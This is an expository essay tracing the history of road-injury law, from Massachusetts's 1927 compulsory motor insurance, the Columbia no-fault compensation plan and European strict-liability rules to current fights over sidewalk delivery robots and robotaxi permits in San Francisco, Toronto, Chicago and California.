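Massachusetts required motorists to have insurance before their first accident. According to Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*, legislators had been considering such bills since 1919. A commission appointed in 1921 preferred to give victims a claim on the car that hit them, but a bill to do so failed. A later committee recommended compulsory insurance in January 1925. The legislature passed its bill that year, and the law took effect on 1 January 1927.

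From then on, nobody could register a car in the state without a certificate showing insurance for injuries to other people. The policy had to cover $5,000 for one person and $10,000 for one accident, but it did not have to cover damaged property. If the owner had lied on the application or broken the terms of the policy, the insurer still had to pay the victim and could then try to get the money back from the owner. A driver refused by every company could go to a board of appeal.

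The law made pedestrians who won their cases much more likely to collect damages, but it did not make drivers liable for anything new. Pedestrians still had to prove negligence and could still lose the whole claim over a small mistake of their own.

Public pressure probably helped to pass the Massachusetts law. The clearest evidence comes from an opponent: *Financial Responsibility of Automobile Drivers*, another paper from the actuaries' proceedings, blamed "popular agitation" for the "notorious Massachusetts law". A hostile writer had reason to exaggerate the public's role, but the years of bills and inquiries also show that legislators thought the subject mattered to voters. Not everyone supported the law. In 1925 two groups tried to put it to a referendum, but one withdrew its petition and the other failed to meet the legal requirements, so Massachusetts never held a vote like Cincinnati's.

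The car makers' trade association opposed compulsory insurance. Motor clubs and dealers agreed, according to *Compulsory Insurance*, a newspaper report from early 1927. The association argued that fear of a ruinous court judgment kept irresponsible drivers in check and that insurance would remove that fear. Hoover's 1924 safety conference had also rejected compulsory insurance as a way of reducing accidents, and recommended licences that the state could suspend or revoke.

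In *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan* (1936), Lewis gave a good answer to the argument that drivers would be less careful if they did not fear having to pay damages. He argued that drivers were careful because they did not want to crash or go to prison. If the prospect of paying damages restrained them, then voluntary insurance encouraged negligence too, yet nobody proposed to ban it. He also warned that accident records were too poor to show whether any law of this kind had changed the number of accidents.

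Lewis wrote that insurance companies owned by shareholders fought compulsory car insurance as hard as they could, even though it would force motorists to buy their product. He said they mainly feared that a state that required insurance would end up selling it. In Massachusetts, an official appointed by the governor set the premiums. Lewis thought the rates were unfair to the companies because motorists had far more votes than insurers.

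The law did get victims paid. Investigators looked at 1,749 accidents in Boston and Worcester involving insured motorists, and found that the insurer had paid nothing in only 139, or 8 per cent. It is very unlikely that the driver was careless and the victim blameless in all the rest. Lewis concluded that insurers were already paying with little regard to fault, although fault still affected how much they paid. But lawsuits over motor accidents nearly doubled under the law, and thousands of drivers were thought to be on the road illegally without insurance.

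### What the Columbia study found

The most thorough American study of these payments began in 1928 with funding from the Rockefeller Foundation. A committee of lawyers and judges ran it for Columbia University's social science research council, and Lewis, a Philadelphia lawyer, directed the research. The committee reported in February 1932.

Its investigators studied about 8,800 accidents. Dougherty's *Review of the Report of the Committee to Study Compensation* lists the places as Philadelphia, New York, San Francisco, Boston, New Haven, and Muncie and Terre Haute in Indiana, while Lewis says the payment figures came from ten localities. The investigators took cases from public records, then asked the people involved what they had lost and what they had received.

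| Result of the accident | Insured car: victim received something | Uninsured car: victim received something | Insured car: payment covered the loss | Uninsured car: payment covered the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% | 69% | 11% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% | 63% | 5% |
| Death | 88% | 17% | 77% | 7% |

In 165 fatal cases, insurers paid an average of $1,400 to families whose medical and funeral bills averaged $570. In another 129, uninsured motorists paid an average of $80 towards bills averaging $600. In 1929, 27.3 per cent of the country's motor vehicles were insured. If insured and uninsured cars were equally likely to kill someone, and the study's rates held nationally, about 36 per cent of bereaved families would have received any money. The true share may have been higher, since insurance was more common in cities, where many of the deaths occurred.

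The study made payments look more adequate than they were. For deaths, it counted only medical and funeral bills as losses, so a widow who had depended on her husband's income might be recorded as fully compensated once those bills were covered. For permanent disabilities, it left out wages lost after the investigator's visit. The study may also have missed some payments by uninsured drivers, since the Connecticut investigators, who checked most carefully, found more of these payments than those elsewhere. Lewis acknowledged this, but the gap in payments between insured and uninsured cars is far too wide for missed payments to explain all of it.

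Even people who were paid often waited a long time. Half of the cases involving death or permanent disability took more than six months to settle, and a third took more than a year. Lawyers took 25 to 50 per cent of a judgment. People with minor injuries often received more than they had lost, while those with serious injuries tended to receive less. An insurer could settle a small claim by paying a little extra, but had good reason to fight a large one.

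### Paying without asking who was at fault

The committee approved of compulsory insurance but thought it did not go far enough. It wanted car owners to pay for injuries whether or not anyone had been careless, as employers already did under workmen's compensation laws. Every owner would have to carry insurance. An injured person would receive medical costs and a weekly payment based on earnings, with fixed amounts for people who had no earnings. A board would decide claims without a jury. In return, victims would give up the right to sue an insured owner for larger damages.

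The plan would pay nothing to an owner or driver who hit a lamp-post, because the committee feared fraud and doubted that a state could make people insure themselves. People injured by stolen cars, hit-and-run drivers or uninsured visitors from other states would be no better off than before. Lewis thought a state could reasonably begin by covering only pedestrians and add other people after a few years' experience.

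The committee estimated that benefits on the scale of Massachusetts's workmen's compensation law would cost owners 2 to 10 per cent less than compulsory liability insurance, while benefits on New York's more generous scale would cost 48 to 61 per cent more.

The leading critic was P. Tecumseh Sherman, a lawyer for the Association of Casualty and Surety Executives, which represented insurers. In *Grounds for Opposing the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*, he imagined a robber who ran into traffic while escaping, was hit by a careful driver, and then drew a pension from that driver, perhaps even while in prison. He also argued that a jaywalker who stumbled while dodging a car might have a claim even if the car never touched him. Sherman added that an employer at least controlled what his workers did, whereas a motorist had no control over a stranger in the road.

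The robber example is a weak objection, since a legislature could have excluded people injured while committing serious crimes. The comparison with employers is harder to judge. Drivers cannot give orders to pedestrians, as employers can to workers, but they choose to bring a dangerous machine among them. Whether that justifies making a careful driver pay for a careless pedestrian's injuries depends on what one thinks the payment is for. Sherman saw it as a penalty and therefore thought it unjust to charge a blameless driver, while Lewis saw it as a way to share the cost of injuries that motoring would always cause.

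Sherman's practical objections were stronger. A factory worker had a job to return to, which gave him a reason to recover and gave the insurer a way to check whether he had. It was much harder to tell when a housewife or a retired man had recovered, and Lewis admitted that exaggerated claims by people without jobs were a serious problem. A successful professional might receive less than a tenth or a fifth of what an injury had cost him. Lewis replied that such people could easily afford their own accident insurance.

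They also disagreed about cost. Sherman argued that making insurance compulsory could by itself nearly double the cost of claims in crowded cities. With New York's benefits added, premiums there might then more than triple. Lewis answered that claims per car had risen about as much elsewhere as in Massachusetts, and that Boston's premiums had gone up because officials redrew the rating zones. His reply was reasonable for Boston, but the committee's cost estimates were already five years old, and no state had experience that could settle the matter.

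### Why no state adopted the plan

In October 1936 a law journal devoted an issue to injuries from car accidents, with articles by Lewis and Sherman. Its *Foreword* (1936) called the compensation plan "as yet untried". Several obstacles together had probably stopped the plan.

The insurers, who knew the subject best and would have had to write the policies, opposed the plan. Most states had not even accepted compulsory liability insurance, a much smaller change. By then a large share of voters drove, and they would have had to pay a premium every year for protection that most of them would never need. The people who stood to gain most were future victims, who could not organise because they did not know who they were. Workmen's compensation, by contrast, had involved employers and workers who already dealt with each other every day.

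The plan also faced legal obstacles. Pennsylvania's constitution allowed the legislature to limit damages for injuries at work but not for other injuries, and it protected trial by jury. Elsbree and Roberts suggested making the compensation scheme optional and ordinary lawsuits so unattractive that hardly anyone would sue, for example by denying damages to any pedestrian hit outside a crosswalk. Although they wanted to help victims, their proposal would have left pedestrians worse off if a legislature had passed the restrictions without the compensation. Even Sherman thought the constitutional problems were secondary, since voters who really wanted the plan could amend a constitution.

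In 1941, Cooley still thought that negligence law might eventually stop governing car accidents, as it largely had for workplace accidents. Meanwhile, American states kept the old fault test and made limited attempts to ensure that drivers could pay damages.

### Liability in Europe

Several European countries changed the legal test for liability. Germany's motor vehicle law of 3 May 1909 made the keeper of a car liable for injuries it caused to people outside it, even without proof that the keeper had been careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, although the German version allowed several defences. The keeper could escape liability by showing that the accident was unavoidable, but a defect or breakdown in the car did not count. The law also capped the amount payable, and a court could reduce it if the injured person had been careless.

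The Netherlands adopted a similar rule in 1924. A motorist who hit someone outside the car had to pay unless he could show force majeure, an outside event he could not have prevented.

France reached a similar rule through its courts. In 1925 a truck in Belfort knocked down and injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. On 13 February 1930 the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that anyone in charge of a thing that injured another person was presumed liable under the Civil Code. To avoid liability, the person in charge had to prove force majeure or some other outside cause for which he was not responsible, not just that he had done nothing wrong.

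Britain kept negligence as the basis for liability and made insurance compulsory. The government appointed a royal commission on transport in 1928, and Parliament passed the Road Traffic Act in 1930. Deak explains in *Compulsory Liability Insurance Under the British Road Traffic Acts* that the Act made it a crime to use a car without insurance covering injuries to other people. The penalty was a fine of up to £50 or up to three months in prison. The policy did not have to cover property damage or injuries to passengers who rode free. Insurers could still set their own premiums but promised not to raise them for the time being.

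The Act had a serious gap because an insurer could refuse to pay if the driver had made a false statement when buying the policy. An injured person might have to sue the driver and bankrupt him before learning whether the policy was valid. Parliament narrowed this loophole in 1934 but did not close it. In May of that year, the House of Lords passed a bill to remove negligence and contributory negligence from claims over car accidents, but by 1936 the Commons had still not passed it.

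Of these four changes, Britain's has the clearest connection to public anger. In 1929, London had fewer than a third as many cars as New York but a similar number of road deaths. Deak describes growing dissatisfaction in the late 1920s, especially over pedestrians who won their cases against drivers who could not pay. The transport minister, Herbert Morrison, told Parliament that these victims' position was an "intolerable injustice". Insurers and motorists opposed the measure at first, but even its opponents conceded that something had to be done.

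Germany acted when cars were still luxuries, so its legislators could place the burden on a small, wealthy group. That probably made the law easier to pass, but it does not show that protest produced it. The Dutch rule came fifteen years later, and its date alone is even weaker evidence that protest played a part. French judges were extending a principle they had already applied to industrial accidents, so public anger could have influenced the Jand'heur judgment only indirectly.

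American supporters of the Columbia compensation plan sometimes cited Europe as a precedent. Sherman pointed out that European laws might make a careful driver pay, but none of them ignored the injured person's fault. The Columbia plan would have gone further by ignoring it.

### The same injury under different rules

Suppose a car hits a man crossing the road, and the injury costs him $5,000 in lost wages and medical bills. A jury decides the driver was 80 per cent at fault for going too fast and the man 20 per cent at fault for not looking.

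Under proportional fault, an injured person who is 20% to blame for a $5,000 loss recovers 80% of it, or $4,000. The other rules give different results.

| Rule | Where it applied | What he recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Most American states, and Britain | Nothing |
| Proportional fault | Georgia, Mississippi, Tennessee and Wisconsin | $4,000 |
| Strict liability | Germany, the Netherlands and France, in different forms | Up to $5,000 |
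| Columbia plan | Nowhere | Medical costs and a fixed weekly benefit, with no deduction for fault |

In practice, American results varied. If the driver had the last clear chance to stop, the man could receive the full $5,000 in a state that otherwise gave him nothing. Jurors like those Judge Ulman described might award him about $4,000 despite the judge's instructions. Under strict liability, a German court could also reduce his award by the same 20 per cent, to $4,000.

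The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more when nobody can prove what happened. Suppose the man was looking carefully, but he remembers nothing and there were no witnesses. He probably loses under negligence because he cannot show that the driver was careless, but under strict liability he can recover the whole $5,000 unless the driver proves a defence.

He would not keep all of an American award either. If his lawyer took a quarter to half of the $4,000, he would have $2,000 to $3,000 toward a $5,000 loss. A Massachusetts policy would have been just enough to cover the largest of these awards. If the driver had no insurance and no property, the man would probably get nothing in Wisconsin or in Germany, which in 1936 still did not generally require motorists to insure.

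## Sidewalk robots: bans, permits and who must yield

The traffic codes of the 1920s gave cars most of the roadway and left pedestrians the sidewalk. Since about 2016, companies have also been sending small delivery robots down the sidewalk, which American laws usually call personal delivery devices. These robots carry meals or groceries short distances from restaurants and shops. Some cities require the robots to yield to pedestrians and others ban them, but people who encounter them still report stepping aside.

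### How the robots find their way

*Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (2023), a study of several Californian cities, describes the typical early robot as a wheeled box about 70 centimetres long and 60 wide. It weighed around 23 kilograms, travelled at up to 6 kilometres an hour and navigated with cameras, ultrasonic sensors and GPS. Some newer robots are much heavier. Those Uber introduced in Philadelphia in March 2026 weigh 68 kilograms (150 pounds), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

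Most of these robots either drive themselves, using software that interprets the camera images, or have a remote operator who sees through the cameras, according to the City of Boston. Of the two companies working in Chicago, Coco Robotics has a person monitoring every robot all the time, while Serve Robotics' machines largely drive themselves and people step in when necessary, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026).

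Both arrangements failed in the same week of March 2026. On the 22nd, a Serve robot went through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at once. Two days later, a Coco robot hit another shelter. Coco said dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator had then chosen to drive through the shelter to get around a post. Neither crash hurt anyone. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) quotes Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks the change of season played a part because rain washes off the winter dirt that makes glass easier for a robot to detect.

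Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive the robots through them. Both changes are sensible, but each addresses a hazard that had already caused a crash. Kumar expects "millions of things" to go wrong that developers cannot predict. Pedestrians also cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering an approaching robot.

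### San Francisco: permits that few companies wanted

In autumn 2016 Walk San Francisco, a pedestrian group, warned city supervisor Norman Yee's office about a delivery robot in nearby Redwood City. The office was too busy to act. About five months later Yee's aide Erica Maybaum read a blog post about a robot in San Francisco. She contacted the public works department, the transport agency and the police, and none of them knew about the robot. The city kept bicycles and Segways off its sidewalks, but no rule covered a machine without a rider.

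Yee proposed a complete ban in May 2017 (Fortune, 2017). He complained that the city's treatment of Airbnb and Uber had taught companies to "act now and ask for forgiveness later". Parents' groups, neighbourhood associations and merchants supported the ban. Other supervisors' offices doubted there was a real problem, and Yee himself wanted to help local businesses. On 5 December the supervisors approved a permit system instead (Associated Press, *Delivery robots will need permits to roam San Francisco*, 2017).

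The city's permits allowed no more than nine robots at a time, with three for each company. The robots could travel at no more than three miles an hour, had to yield to pedestrians, and could operate only for research and testing in certain industrial districts. According to a newspaper report reposted by SupplyChainBrain, the sidewalk had to be at least six feet wide. The 2018 rules also required a warning noise, headlights after dark, insurance and a label with the company's contact details. A human operator had to stay within thirty feet of the robot.

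Starship, Marble and Postmates, three delivery robot companies, had told the supervisors that they welcomed regulation, but at first none applied for a permit. Postmates eventually got one, but by 2023 all three had stopped using robots in the city. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots* attributes this to the strict rules, as did Maybaum.

A low speed limit and a duty to yield make collisions less likely or less harmful. The thirty-foot rule may do so too, but it also removes the main commercial reason for using a robot, because a company that pays someone to walk behind it saves no labour. In practice, the permit system came close to the ban that Yee had first proposed.

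San Francisco still uses this system. Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* lists the limit of nine robots, the thirty-foot rule and the industrial districts. A permit lasts up to 180 days, with two possible extensions of 90 days. Any interested party can appeal a permit within ten days by paying $525 in fees, and the Board of Supervisors can then overrule the decision by a majority vote. A resident can therefore object before a robot arrives, whereas a pedestrian in 1910 could usually sue only after a car had hit him.

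### Toronto: a ban on grounds of disability

Toronto's council was responding to a provincial plan. In September 2021 Ontario's transport ministry asked for comments on a ten-year pilot for "micro-utility devices", which included delivery robots and small snowploughs. Under the proposed terms, as described in a City of Toronto briefing, a robot could weigh up to 125 kilograms, measure up to 74 centimetres across and travel at 10 kilometres an hour on sidewalks. It would need lights and audible signals and would have to yield to pedestrians. Each city could decide whether to take part.

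On 15 November, the city's accessibility committee asked the council to prohibit the robots on sidewalks and cycle tracks (Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee, *Automated Micro-Utility Devices*, 2021). The City of Toronto published a letter making the committee's case. According to the letter, the vote was unanimous, Ontario's accessibility law obliges the city to remove barriers, and the pilot would add "yet another dangerous hazard" for people with low vision or limited mobility, and for children and older residents.

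Disability groups then lobbied the full council. In *Tell Toronto City Council to Ban Robots from Sidewalks* (2021), the AODA Alliance, which campaigns for better enforcement of that law, asked its supporters to write to councillors. The charity March of Dimes Canada also wrote in support of a ban. David Lepofsky, the alliance's chairman, told Global News that the province's safeguards, including the duty to yield, were not enough.

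Another letter to the mayor, also headed *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (2021), opposed the ban. It supported accessible sidewalks but called for achieving them through regulation and a wider study of obstructions such as construction hoardings. It also argued that robots could reduce traffic congestion by replacing larger delivery vehicles.

They were right that other things block sidewalks too. But unlike a robot, a hoarding stays in place, so someone who uses the street every day can learn to avoid it. The disagreement over yielding is partly about how much room a robot leaves. American accessibility standards set the minimum clear width for a wheelchair route at 36 inches, about 91 centimetres. The table gives the space left when a robot stops at the edge of a sidewalk.

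| Sidewalk width | Beside a robot 60 cm wide | Beside a robot 74 cm wide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 feet (152 cm) | 92 cm | 78 cm |
| 6 feet (183 cm) | 123 cm | 109 cm |

A wheelchair user can get past either robot on the wider sidewalk. On the narrower one, she can barely pass the smaller robot and cannot pass the larger one, even if it has stopped as the rules require. The larger robot would have to back up or leave the sidewalk. A lamp-post or a robot standing a few centimetres from the edge would leave even less room. These figures support Lepofsky's doubts about narrow sidewalks, but they do not show that a city must ban robots from wide ones.

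Toronto's city council voted to ban sidewalk robots in mid-December 2021, when some restaurants in the city were using robots from the company Tiny Mile. Carey (2021) reported in *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* that the ban would last until a provincial pilot was in place. The AODA Alliance described it in *Important Victory! Toronto City Council Today Banned Robots from Sidewalks* (2021) as a ban pending consultation and a study by city staff. Councillors thus adopted it as a temporary measure, but MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported in 2026 that it was still in force.

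### Chicago: a pilot with an end date

In September 2022 Chicago's city council approved a two-year pilot to find out whether sidewalk robots could use sidewalks and crosswalks safely without inconveniencing pedestrians (Wetli, 2022, *The Robots Are Coming*). Coco did not start operating there until late 2024. In May 2025 a council committee took up the renewal of its permit, as McDevitt reported for The Daily Line, a political news service. Serve followed in September 2025 with fifty robots. By May 2026 the two companies had about a hundred in the city.

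Josh Robertson, a father on Chicago's North Side, was pleased to see his first robot, but changed his mind when he met one on a walk with his family. Its headlights were on, he said, and "we instinctively got out of its way". He started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot, publish its findings on safety and accessibility, hold a public hearing and set clear rules. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reported just over 800 signatures. The petition had about 3,700 by March 2026, and MyJoyOnline later reported around 4,400.

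Signers most often complained that robots got in the way, such as by stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. People who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches also reported problems, and some signers described collisions. Anthony Jonas needed stitches after he came around a corner, stumbled over a robot and cut his eyelid on its flag, which the company had fitted to make the robot easier to see.

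Robertson gathered these reports from people who had come to a petition against the robots, so they cannot show how often such incidents happen. The companies must report injuries to the city, and in December 2025 the city added a category for robots to its 311 complaints line. Officials also review monthly reports from both companies. Robertson's main demand is that they publish what they have learned, which is reasonable because a pilot is supposed to produce evidence.

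In early 2026 Coco and Serve asked to expand across the whole 1st Ward. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting on 2 February, then surveyed residents. Almost 500 replied, and more than 83 per cent "strongly disagreed" that robots should be allowed to operate across the ward, according to Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots*. La Spata refused the expansion but did not ask Coco to leave the small part of the ward where it already operated, as Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026) noted.

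The survey is a poor measure of opinion across the ward. A Chicago ward has roughly 55,000 residents, so the 415 or so people who strongly disagreed were less than one per cent of them, and people who disliked the robots had more reason to reply. The petition's 4,400 signatures amount to about one for every 600 Chicagoans. Cincinnati's petition for speed governors drew a far larger share of the population, but the measure failed in a citywide vote. The Chicago protesters got a result because they needed to persuade only one alderman.

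The robots continued to attract complaints. On 31 August 2026 a woman out for a run filmed a group of Coco robots blocking a sidewalk. Coco apologised and said a deployment error had made several of them change route at the same time as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Such a jam is a fault in how the fleet operates, since each robot might have handled an empty sidewalk well.

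In October, two class actions accused the delivery robot companies Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, meaning data that can identify a person by physical features such as the face, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. A Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and the company uses the video to develop autonomous navigation. Serve gave footage from one of its robots to the Los Angeles police in 2023, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The lawsuits' claims are unproven, but they concern a grievance that pedestrians of the 1920s did not have, because cars then did not record the people they passed.

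The pilot will end in May 2027 unless a majority of the city council votes to continue it. That gives opponents an advantage, because they can win if the council does nothing.

### States that let the robots in

American cities control most of their own sidewalks, but a state legislature can allow the robots throughout the state at once. Virginia had already approved them when Yee proposed his ban in 2017. By 2019 Idaho, Wisconsin, Arizona, Washington and Florida had also done so, and more states have since.

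These laws differ in how much control they leave to cities. Virginia's allows the robots on sidewalks and crosswalks by default, but a city or county can ban them. Pennsylvania's 2020 law classifies delivery robots as pedestrians. This gives them a right to use the sidewalk but doesn't establish who must yield, because two pedestrians who meet have equal claims to the space. A legislature that wants people to go first has to separately require robots to yield.

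A city might use fees to resist sidewalk robots that its state has already allowed. In May 2026 Jeffery Young, a Philadelphia council member, proposed a $1,000 surcharge on every sidewalk robot delivery. The Philadelphia Inquirer judged that the fee would force the robots out of service and might provoke a lawsuit. As with San Francisco's permits, the robots would remain legal but would no longer be worth using. Glendale, California, where robots appeared without the council's permission, has instead considered banning them temporarily while it writes rules on insurance, accessibility and crowded areas.

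Companies have helped write some local rules. When Palo Alto revised its regulations in 2018, the council agreed to Starship's requests for longer permits, a larger area and a speed limit of 5 miles an hour instead of 2.4. Operators there had to carry insurance of $2 million to $4 million and report serious collisions within 24 hours. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots* found that Starship had moved so quickly that most permit rules in California in 2019 followed its system, and that later rules borrowed heavily from the early ones. The resulting rules tended to suit Starship's type of robot.

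Los Angeles's business leaders had a similar advantage in 1924 because they had a traffic ordinance ready. In Palo Alto, a company openly asked for changes that elected councillors could have refused. Companies plausibly had comparable influence on state legislatures, but the Californian study covered mainly cities.

### What the companies say about safety and traffic

The companies argue that their robots should be compared with delivery cars. Vignesh Ram of Serve told ABC7 Chicago that a robot has 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy, the energy of its motion. That figure depends heavily on the speeds chosen, because kinetic energy rises with weight and with the square of speed. A 150-pound robot at 5 miles an hour, the top speed that both companies give for Chicago, has about 1/670th of the energy of a 4,000-pound car at 25. For the ratio to be 1/3,000th with the car still at 25, the robot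 would have to be moving at less than 2.5 miles an hour.

Ram's main point still holds after the correction, because a robot is far less likely than a car to kill someone. But a robot makes most of its journey among people on foot, rather than in the roadway as a delivery car does. Replacing the car therefore reduces a serious risk in the street and adds a much smaller one, along with a good deal of inconvenience, to the sidewalk.

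How many cars the robots replace is also uncertain. Kashani says every robot trip is "one less trip a car has to make". Alexander Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, asks whether people who reject the robots would prefer the same burrito to arrive in a car or a truck. But when Coco came to Chicago, its co-founder Zach Rash said its robots would complement human drivers, not replace them, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024).

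They cannot both be true of every delivery. Suppose that of a hundred robot deliveries, sixty would otherwise have gone by car and twenty-five by bicycle, and customers would not have ordered the other fifteen. The robots would remove sixty car trips and put a hundred robot trips on the sidewalk. Emissions would still fall, because the robots run on batteries, but by less than Kashani's statement implies. Chicago's transport department said at the start that it wanted to learn whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips, and the answer depends on how many of the deliveries would otherwise have gone by car.

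Delivery workers also object, because if robots replace drivers, they would remove jobs as well as cars. Alex Marshall, president of a British union whose members include couriers, told MyJoyOnline that his union would press for a ban if robots spread across the country, and that the human impact would be "massive". The companies therefore have to persuade residents that robots will reduce delivery traffic without making drivers fear for their jobs.

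### Stepping aside for a smaller machine

Fear made many pedestrians give way to early cars, but delivery robots ought to give way to pedestrians. They are small, most move at about walking pace, and San Francisco's rules and Ontario's proposed rules required them to yield. Robertson's family stepped aside anyway, and he says others have had to step into the street. Ardy Kassakhian, a Glendale councillor, saw a robot and an elderly person in what he called a "stand-off".

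One reason is that the robot is not always the weaker party. At 5 miles an hour, a 150-pound robot moves nearly twice as fast as a 176-pound person walking at four feet a second, and has almost three times the kinetic energy. At full speed, the heaviest robot in Ontario's proposal would have had about eight times the walker's energy. Serve and Coco say their robots slow down near people, but a pedestrian who sees one approaching at full speed has to trust that it will.

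Yielding also works differently on a sidewalk. A driver who stops at a crosswalk leaves the way clear, because the car's path and the pedestrian's only cross briefly. A sidewalk robot and a pedestrian often move along the same narrow strip, so a robot that stops to yield may still force the pedestrian to walk round it. This helps explain why so many of the Chicago complaints are about robots standing still. A better rule would require robots to leave a clear path of a certain width, or to stay off sidewalks too narrow for that. San Francisco's six-foot minimum is a step in this direction.

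For most people, moving over for a robot takes a second or two and is mildly irritating. Someone in a wheelchair may be unable to leave the sidewalk except at a ramp, and someone who is blind may not know that a robot has stopped ahead. Disabled people were not prominent in the fights over early cars, when the most sympathetic victims were children. They have become the most effective opponents of sidewalk robots, partly because they can cite accessibility laws that did not exist in the 1920s.

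This evidence does not show how often people give way to robots. The study of California's rules drew on 13 formal interviews and more than 20 informal ones, but these were with officials and companies. Injury reports and calls to 311 do not help much either, because people rarely report having to step aside. To find out, researchers would have to watch a sample of encounters on ordinary sidewalks and record who moved first, counting people who use wheelchairs or canes separately.

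The companies have so far been gentler with the public than the motor clubs were. Earlier campaigners hired a clown to play a jaywalker, whereas Serve paid for an advertisement at the repaired bus shelter, written in the robot's voice, apologising for its "dramatic entrance". But some people in the industry expect the public to adjust. Danny Pass, Starship's European operations director, says that its robots are polite and careful and that sharing a pavement with one is simply a new experience for many people. The roboticists Major and Shah, quoted in the Californian study, go further and write that robots in public places will require people to "incorporate their needs into the way we organise society", which is similar to what Charles Hayes of the Chicago Motor Club wanted for cars.

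He had a growing number of motorists on his side. Robot delivery customers, by contrast, don't own the robots, and they can get the same meal from a human courier if the city bans them. Opponents of the robots also have better access to the people making the rules. Pedestrians had no listed representative on the committee that drafted the 1926 model code, whereas Toronto's council heard from an official accessibility committee before it voted.

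## Robotaxi protests and the fight over who may permit them

Many American cities cannot keep robotaxis off their roads, though they can usually keep delivery robots off their sidewalks. In California, state agencies issue the robotaxi permits. In Minnesota, it is unclear whether cities may make rules for driverless cars. Opponents have therefore had to argue about who should decide whether to allow robotaxis, as well as about the cars themselves.

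Most of the argument concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In June 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave the company's own figure of 13 operating areas. By either count, Waymo kept expanding while several cities were trying to restrict it.

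### Who objects, and to what

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers fear for their jobs. Safer robotaxis would not reassure them, because the better the cars work, the sooner they can replace drivers. In 1923, organised labour sided with motorists when Cincinnati's Central Labor Council opposed speed governors. Early cars and trucks gave many people the driving work that robotaxis now take away.

The number of jobs at risk so far is modest but not trivial. In late 2025 Waymo said it was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. If a full-time driver carries about 75 passengers a week, it would take roughly 3,000 drivers to provide those rides. Fewer jobs would be lost if some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

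Taxi owners also have money at stake. A New York taxi needs a medallion, a licence the city issues in limited numbers. Medallions sold for more than a million dollars at their peak in about 2014, and many drivers borrowed heavily to buy one. Cheap rides from a driverless fleet would reduce what owners can earn from their medallions.

Firefighters and police want robotaxis to stay out of emergency scenes and to move when told, and a company could meet those demands without leaving the city. Some street-safety campaigners object more broadly. They argue that a robotaxi is still a car and takes up as much street space as any other.

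Disabled people are on both sides. Some have criticised robotaxis that cannot carry a wheelchair or that stop too far from the curb. But supporters in Minnesota argue that robotaxis would prevent drivers from discriminating against disabled riders, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). A blind person who has been refused rides because of a guide dog has a good reason to want a driverless car. Sidewalk robots offer disabled pedestrians no such benefit, which helps explain why disability groups opposed them more consistently in Toronto.

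### San Francisco in 2023

San Francisco was the first large American city to have this fight. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, a state agency, voted three to one to let Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, reported 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with her department's work. Taxi drivers protested, and a street-safety group called Safe Street Rebel had spent part of the summer temporarily disabling the cars.

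The commission had postponed its vote twice, so the objections may have delayed the decision, but they did not change it. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its fleet while the department investigated. In October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

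Waymo faced the same protesters, fire chief and taxi drivers as Cruise, but it kept its permits. This suggests that the injury and Cruise's handling of it, more than the protests, ended Cruise's service. But the protests had already made driverless cars a political subject, and officials may have acted faster after the injury as a result, though nobody can test that.

In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo car during Lunar New Year celebrations, and in June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. Neither crowd had gathered to oppose robotaxis, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about driverless cars. Some people may have resented the cameras or Waymo, or may have attacked whatever was nearby.

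Waymo temporarily suspended service in the affected part of Los Angeles, but the state did not withdraw its permission. In November 2025 the DMV greatly expanded the area where Waymo could operate, and the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California that month.

### City, state and federal powers

A robotaxi company in California needs permits from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, according to KALW's *California DMV approves expanded testing areas for Waymos* (2025). Broadly, the DMV decides where and under what conditions the cars may drive, and the commission decides whether they may carry passengers.

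San Diego shows how the two steps work. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a larger operating area that included the city. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* then asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for that area and for a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission's consumer protection division approved the plan on 14 August 2026 in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The second approval came almost nine months after the first, and neither required a vote of San Diego's council.

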